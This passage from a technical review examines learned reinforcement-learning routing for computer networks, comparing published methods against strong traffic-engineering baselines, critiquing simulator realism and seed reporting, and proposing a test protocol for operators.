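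*MATE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned routing method against strong baselines. A program at each edge router splits traffic using only that router's own traffic history and link measurements. The programs train together in one place. A critic estimates how much better or worse the whole network would have done if one router had decided differently while the others kept their choices, so each program learns from its own router's effect on the network. The researchers ran the method on a Chinese wide-area testbed and simulated a larger network with 43 nodes.

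On the testbed's version of the Abilene network, the method scored 1.1 or lower in up to 90.1% of test cases. In most scenarios it beat COPE, a method without learning that optimises for expected demand while limiting the damage from unexpected demand. On measured traffic it came close to FIGRET, a neural network with a central view of the network, but did not generally beat it. Its advantage is speed, because a router computes a decision in 2 to 3 milliseconds without waiting for a central program. These gains are far smaller than those in the table above, but they are much better evidence because the baselines already respond to load.

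Wumian and colleagues also went beyond shortest-path baselines, comparing RLSR-Routing with an algorithm they describe as in use at a major telecom supplier. RLSR-Routing kept the busiest link less full. But they tested it with randomly generated traffic on a mesh network, and other researchers cannot easily repeat a comparison with a company's own algorithm.

### What operators run

The traffic-engineering baselines matter because large operators already use similar methods. According to *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (2026), from Microsoft Research, most deployed systems for wide-area networks have a central controller that periodically collects traffic demands, runs an optimisation or a simpler heuristic, and programs the network.

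*GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and two American universities, reports that Google's B4, the network between its data centres, used an algorithm called Waterfill, and that Microsoft's SWAN used an approximate linear programme. Many operators aim for max-min fairness, which raises all flows' shares together, stopping each flow when its demand is met or it reaches a full link. If three flows need 2, 5 and 6 megabits per second on a link of 10, the first gets 2 and the other two get 4 each.

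On the cloud networks that Bothra and colleagues studied, an exact solution took about 350 seconds, during which the traffic changed by about 20%. A version of Waterfill took about 2 seconds but reached only 92% of the optimum. Their method divides the problem into one small calculation per flow, runs these in parallel on a graphics processor and starts from the previous answer. On production traffic from two large cloud networks, it came close to the optimum 4 to 10 times faster than the best existing methods. They estimate that an efficiency gain of a few per cent can save a large operator over $100 million a year.

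Bothra and colleagues set learned solvers aside because those solvers do not support objectives such as max-min fairness. One such solver, Teal, uses reinforcement learning to find an initial solution, then improves it with conventional optimisation. Teal's designers found that the optimisation was too slow without this initial solution, so the learning did help. But an operator that already runs Waterfill has little reason to adopt a learned router just because it beats OSPF.

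As of late 2026, no large operator appears to have publicly reported using reinforcement learning to choose routes in its production network. Operators publish little about their controllers, so an unreported system could exist. Public work still describes reinforcement learning as a prospect. *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering* (Alam, Kolar and Thottan, 2024), a survey on Amazon's research site, calls it a promising tool for cloud networks, which need fast approximations. *Teaching Networks to Think* (FABRIC, 2026) describes researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and George Washington University who are developing learned traffic engineering on FABRIC, a testbed for network research.

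### Flow-level and packet-level simulators

Researchers often train routers in a flow-level simulator, which adds up the flows on each link and ignores individual packets. This is fast, but it leaves out how TCP reacts to congestion. If two downloads that could each use 3 megabits per second share a link of 4, the simulator records a load of 150%. On a real link, TCP slows the senders until their combined rate fits, so the controller measures a load of about 100% and can't tell how much more they could have sent.

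Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Sub-Second Routing Optimization in Computer Networks requires Packet-Level Dynamics*, tested whether training in a flow-level simulator carries over to a packet-level one. They took MAGNNETO, a router that sets link weights and had beaten shortest-path routing in its own flow-level simulator, and ran it on random networks of 6 to 10 nodes in PackeRL, which simulates every packet with ns-3. There, MAGNNETO delivered 5.6% less data than shortest-path routing with fixed weights under medium traffic, half of it TCP, and 4.5% less under heavy TCP traffic.

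Boltres and colleagues then trained a simplified version, M-Slim, directly in PackeRL. It delivered 0.4% less data than the fixed routes under medium traffic and 3.3% more under heavy traffic. They attribute MAGNNETO's shortfall to its training simulator. This is plausible, but M-Slim also has a different neural network and computes its weights in a single pass, so the comparison does not isolate the simulator's effect. They also wrote that even the best of MAGNNETO's trained copies did not beat the fixed routes, but in their figures for heavy TCP traffic one copy did, with 63.2 megabytes against 61.7 for the fixed routes.

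PackeRL still paused the simulation while the neural network computed. M-Slim and FieldLines, the group's other method from 2024, were among the earlier methods that failed when the group simulated realistic delays in 2026.

Even the 2026 simulator made generous assumptions. Boltres and colleagues counted only a fifth of the measured computing time because they assumed special hardware would be faster, and their new method performed worse as they counted more of it. Messages between routers used separate channels with unlimited capacity. The simulator left out the time to rewrite forwarding tables, which can also take milliseconds. The researchers also set the traffic so high that fixed routes were bound to lose packets, which favours a method that reacts to load. At low load in the 2024 tests, M-Slim delivered about 2.4% less mixed traffic than the fixed routes.

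Emulation with Mininet avoids some of these problems because it runs real TCP software. But all the virtual switches share one computer's processor, so a slow result can come from the computer instead of the route. Rego and colleagues cite earlier measurements, partly their own, in which Mininet performed much like a real SDN. Those measurements don't show that Mininet is accurate in every later experiment, especially one with dozens of switches and heavy traffic.

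### Digital twins

A digital twin, such as the one in AIMTWIN, is a model of a particular network that a program updates with live measurements. Trying changes on the twin first spares users the effects of exploration, but the learner also picks up the twin's errors, just as Pensieve learned from replayed recordings that misrepresented real connections.

Iqbal, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin for Congestion-Aware Predictive Traffic Routing using Graph MPNNs*, built a twin that uses a neural network to label each link as congested or not, then sends commands to move part of the traffic from congested links to free ones. Compared with OSPF, files transferred 180.5% faster and delay fell by 52%. But the "physical" network was itself a simulation, with randomly generated topologies and synthetic file transfers, because repeatedly rebuilding a real network would have been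 difficult. The experiment therefore could not show how far the twin would deviate from real equipment. With OSPF as the baseline, the gain is also little evidence of whether the twin was necessary.

Better evidence for a twin would come from comparing its predicted delays with measured ones. Before each change, the controller would store the delay that the twin predicts for the new route, and afterwards the delay it measures. It should keep separate records for quiet and busy hours, because a twin can look accurate for weeks of light traffic and still be wrong when traffic is heavy. By the queueing formula that Khanna and Zinky used, a twin that underestimates a link's utilisation by 5 percentage points predicts a delay of 1.8 transmission times instead of 2 on a half-full link, but 6.7 instead of 10 on a link that is 90% full.

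### Unseen networks, traffic and failures

A Q-table usually works for only one network, because its rows refer to particular switches or paths. For example, QR-SDN's entry for "flow A on the fast path" has no meaning on another topology. Graph neural networks can make decisions on topologies they were not trained on.

Boltres and colleagues trained FieldLines on networks of at most 10 nodes and tested it on networks of up to 250. It still worked on the largest networks but hardly adapted, changing about 0.3% of its forwarding choices from one step to the next, compared with 3.6% to 4.4% on the smallest. Its results on the largest networks were almost the same as those of fixed routes. M-Slim trained on only two well-known research networks, yet on the largest networks it delivered 4.5% more data than fixed routes under heavy TCP traffic.

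More realistic training networks did not always help. In the 2026 experiments, a router trained on an artificial five-node network did well on networks of up to 100 nodes. Training on Google's 12-node B4 topology gave worse results on all but the smallest test networks. One successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that another will succeed, and a designer should try several training networks.

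The 2024 tests also included link failures, averaging 2.4 per half-second run, on networks of 11 to 25 nodes. Under heavy TCP traffic, M-Slim delivered 2.7% more data than the fixed routes, which the simulator recomputed after each failure, and MAGNNETO delivered 4.3% less. Half a second is long enough to test the immediate reaction to a failure, but not whether routes return to normal after a repair. Q-routing had trouble returning to its normal routes when load fell. The 2026 simulator did not include link failures.

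Chen and colleagues compared their method with FIGRET under failures, and theirs had the lower median score in most scenarios. A median doesn't show the worst cases, which matter most to an operator. If a router scores 1.05 after each of nine failures and 3 after a tenth, its median is 1.05, even though the tenth failure may cut off a city's video.

"Unseen" test traffic is often similar to the training traffic. Boltres and colleagues generated fresh traffic for each test, but from the same statistical models as in training. Their tests show that the router has not memorised particular flows, but not how it would handle a different kind of traffic, such as a new video service that sends short bursts all evening. Rotman and colleagues did include such changes when they tested Pensieve on unfamiliar recordings.

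### Code, seeds and shared benchmarks

A neural network's performance depends partly on its random starting weights and on random choices during training, so researchers train several copies with different seeds, the numbers that start the random generator. In 2024, Boltres and colleagues trained 16 copies each of M-Slim and FieldLines but reported results from only the better half, to exclude copies that had not learned properly.

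Reporting only the better half of the trained copies can change the conclusion. If eight of 16 copies deliver 3% more data than fixed routes and the other eight deliver 5% less, the better half shows an average gain of 3%, while the full set shows an average loss of 1%. An operator could train 16 copies and keep the best, but would have to choose it in a simulator, and that copy may not be the best on the real network. In 2026 the group trained eight copies of each method and showed the spread of their results.

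The group published its code both times, which is still unusual. According to Boltres and colleagues, only a small share of the researchers who apply reinforcement learning to routing have released their training environments. Several shared tools exist, but they differ in what they include:

- REPETITA and YATES allow repeatable comparisons of traffic-engineering methods, but they do not simulate packets.
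- PRISMA simulates packets and the delay of messages between routers, but only UDP traffic.
- RL4NET++ simulates packets, but ignores the delay of messages and of the neural network's computation.
- PackeRL simulates TCP and UDP packets, and its 2026 extension adds both delays, but each demand still follows a single path.

The last limit matters because the strongest traffic-engineering methods split traffic over several paths, which still makes them hard to test in the most realistic simulators. The common packet simulators have no complete version of multipath TCP, so Boltres and colleagues could not test Teal in PackeRL.

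Researchers can download maps of real networks and separate traffic recordings, but no large public dataset combines topologies, detailed network states and routing decisions. Even with one, a learning algorithm would need a simulator or a real network to learn how unused routes would have performed.

### A test protocol

An operator that wanted to know whether a learned controller would improve its network could proceed as follows.

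1. Choose strong baselines. These should include shortest paths, an equal split, a split in proportion to capacity and a linear programme that the controller solves again in every interval from the latest measurements. All methods should use the same paths, the same measurements and the same time between decisions. The linear programme with perfect knowledge of demand serves only as the yardstick.
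2. Simulate packets, with TCP and with video players that adapt their bitrate. The clock should keep running while measurements travel, the controller computes and the switches change their rules, and the simulator should use the full computing time on the hardware that the operator would buy.
3. Vary the load from 20% to 120% of the point at which the best split fills a link. The load should then fall again, to reveal whether the learner returns to its earlier routes. Some runs should include a switch that stops answering probes and a link that loses half its capacity without failing.
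4. Test on networks and kinds of traffic that the designers kept out of training. Nobody should adjust the learner after seeing those results.
5. Train at least 20 copies and report all of them, including the worst. Each copy and each baseline should face the same traffic sequences, so that a lucky evening does not decide the ranking.
6. Start measuring with the first packet. If the learner explores on live traffic, its exploration belongs in the average. The results should include stalls, refused sessions and the experience of the worst-served viewers as well as average delay.
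7. Run the controller alongside the existing one for several weeks without letting it install any rules. This tests whether it copes with missing measurements, keeps to its time limit and avoids loops. It cannot show what the proposed routes would have done to the traffic, so a live trial still has to follow.

The live trial cannot copy Puffer's random assignment of visits. Videos using different bitrate methods rarely affect each other, but two routing controllers on one network share its links. If the learned controller moves its flows onto a path that the old controller also uses, it slows the old controller's videos and so looks better by comparison. The operator should therefore run one controller at a time on the whole network, choosing between them at random for each period of, for example, two hours. After each switch, the operator should discard data from the first few minutes, while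 flows move and queues empty.

A network with 1,000 simultaneous viewers delivers two years of video in under 18 hours. Yan and colleagues thought that amount was necessary to detect a 15% difference. But the viewers share links and busy evenings, so their results are not independent, and the number of two-hour periods matters more than the number of viewers. Eight weeks contain 672 of these periods, enough for each controller to have many busy evenings. The operator should also decide in advance how large an increase in stalls will end the trial and return the network to the old controller.
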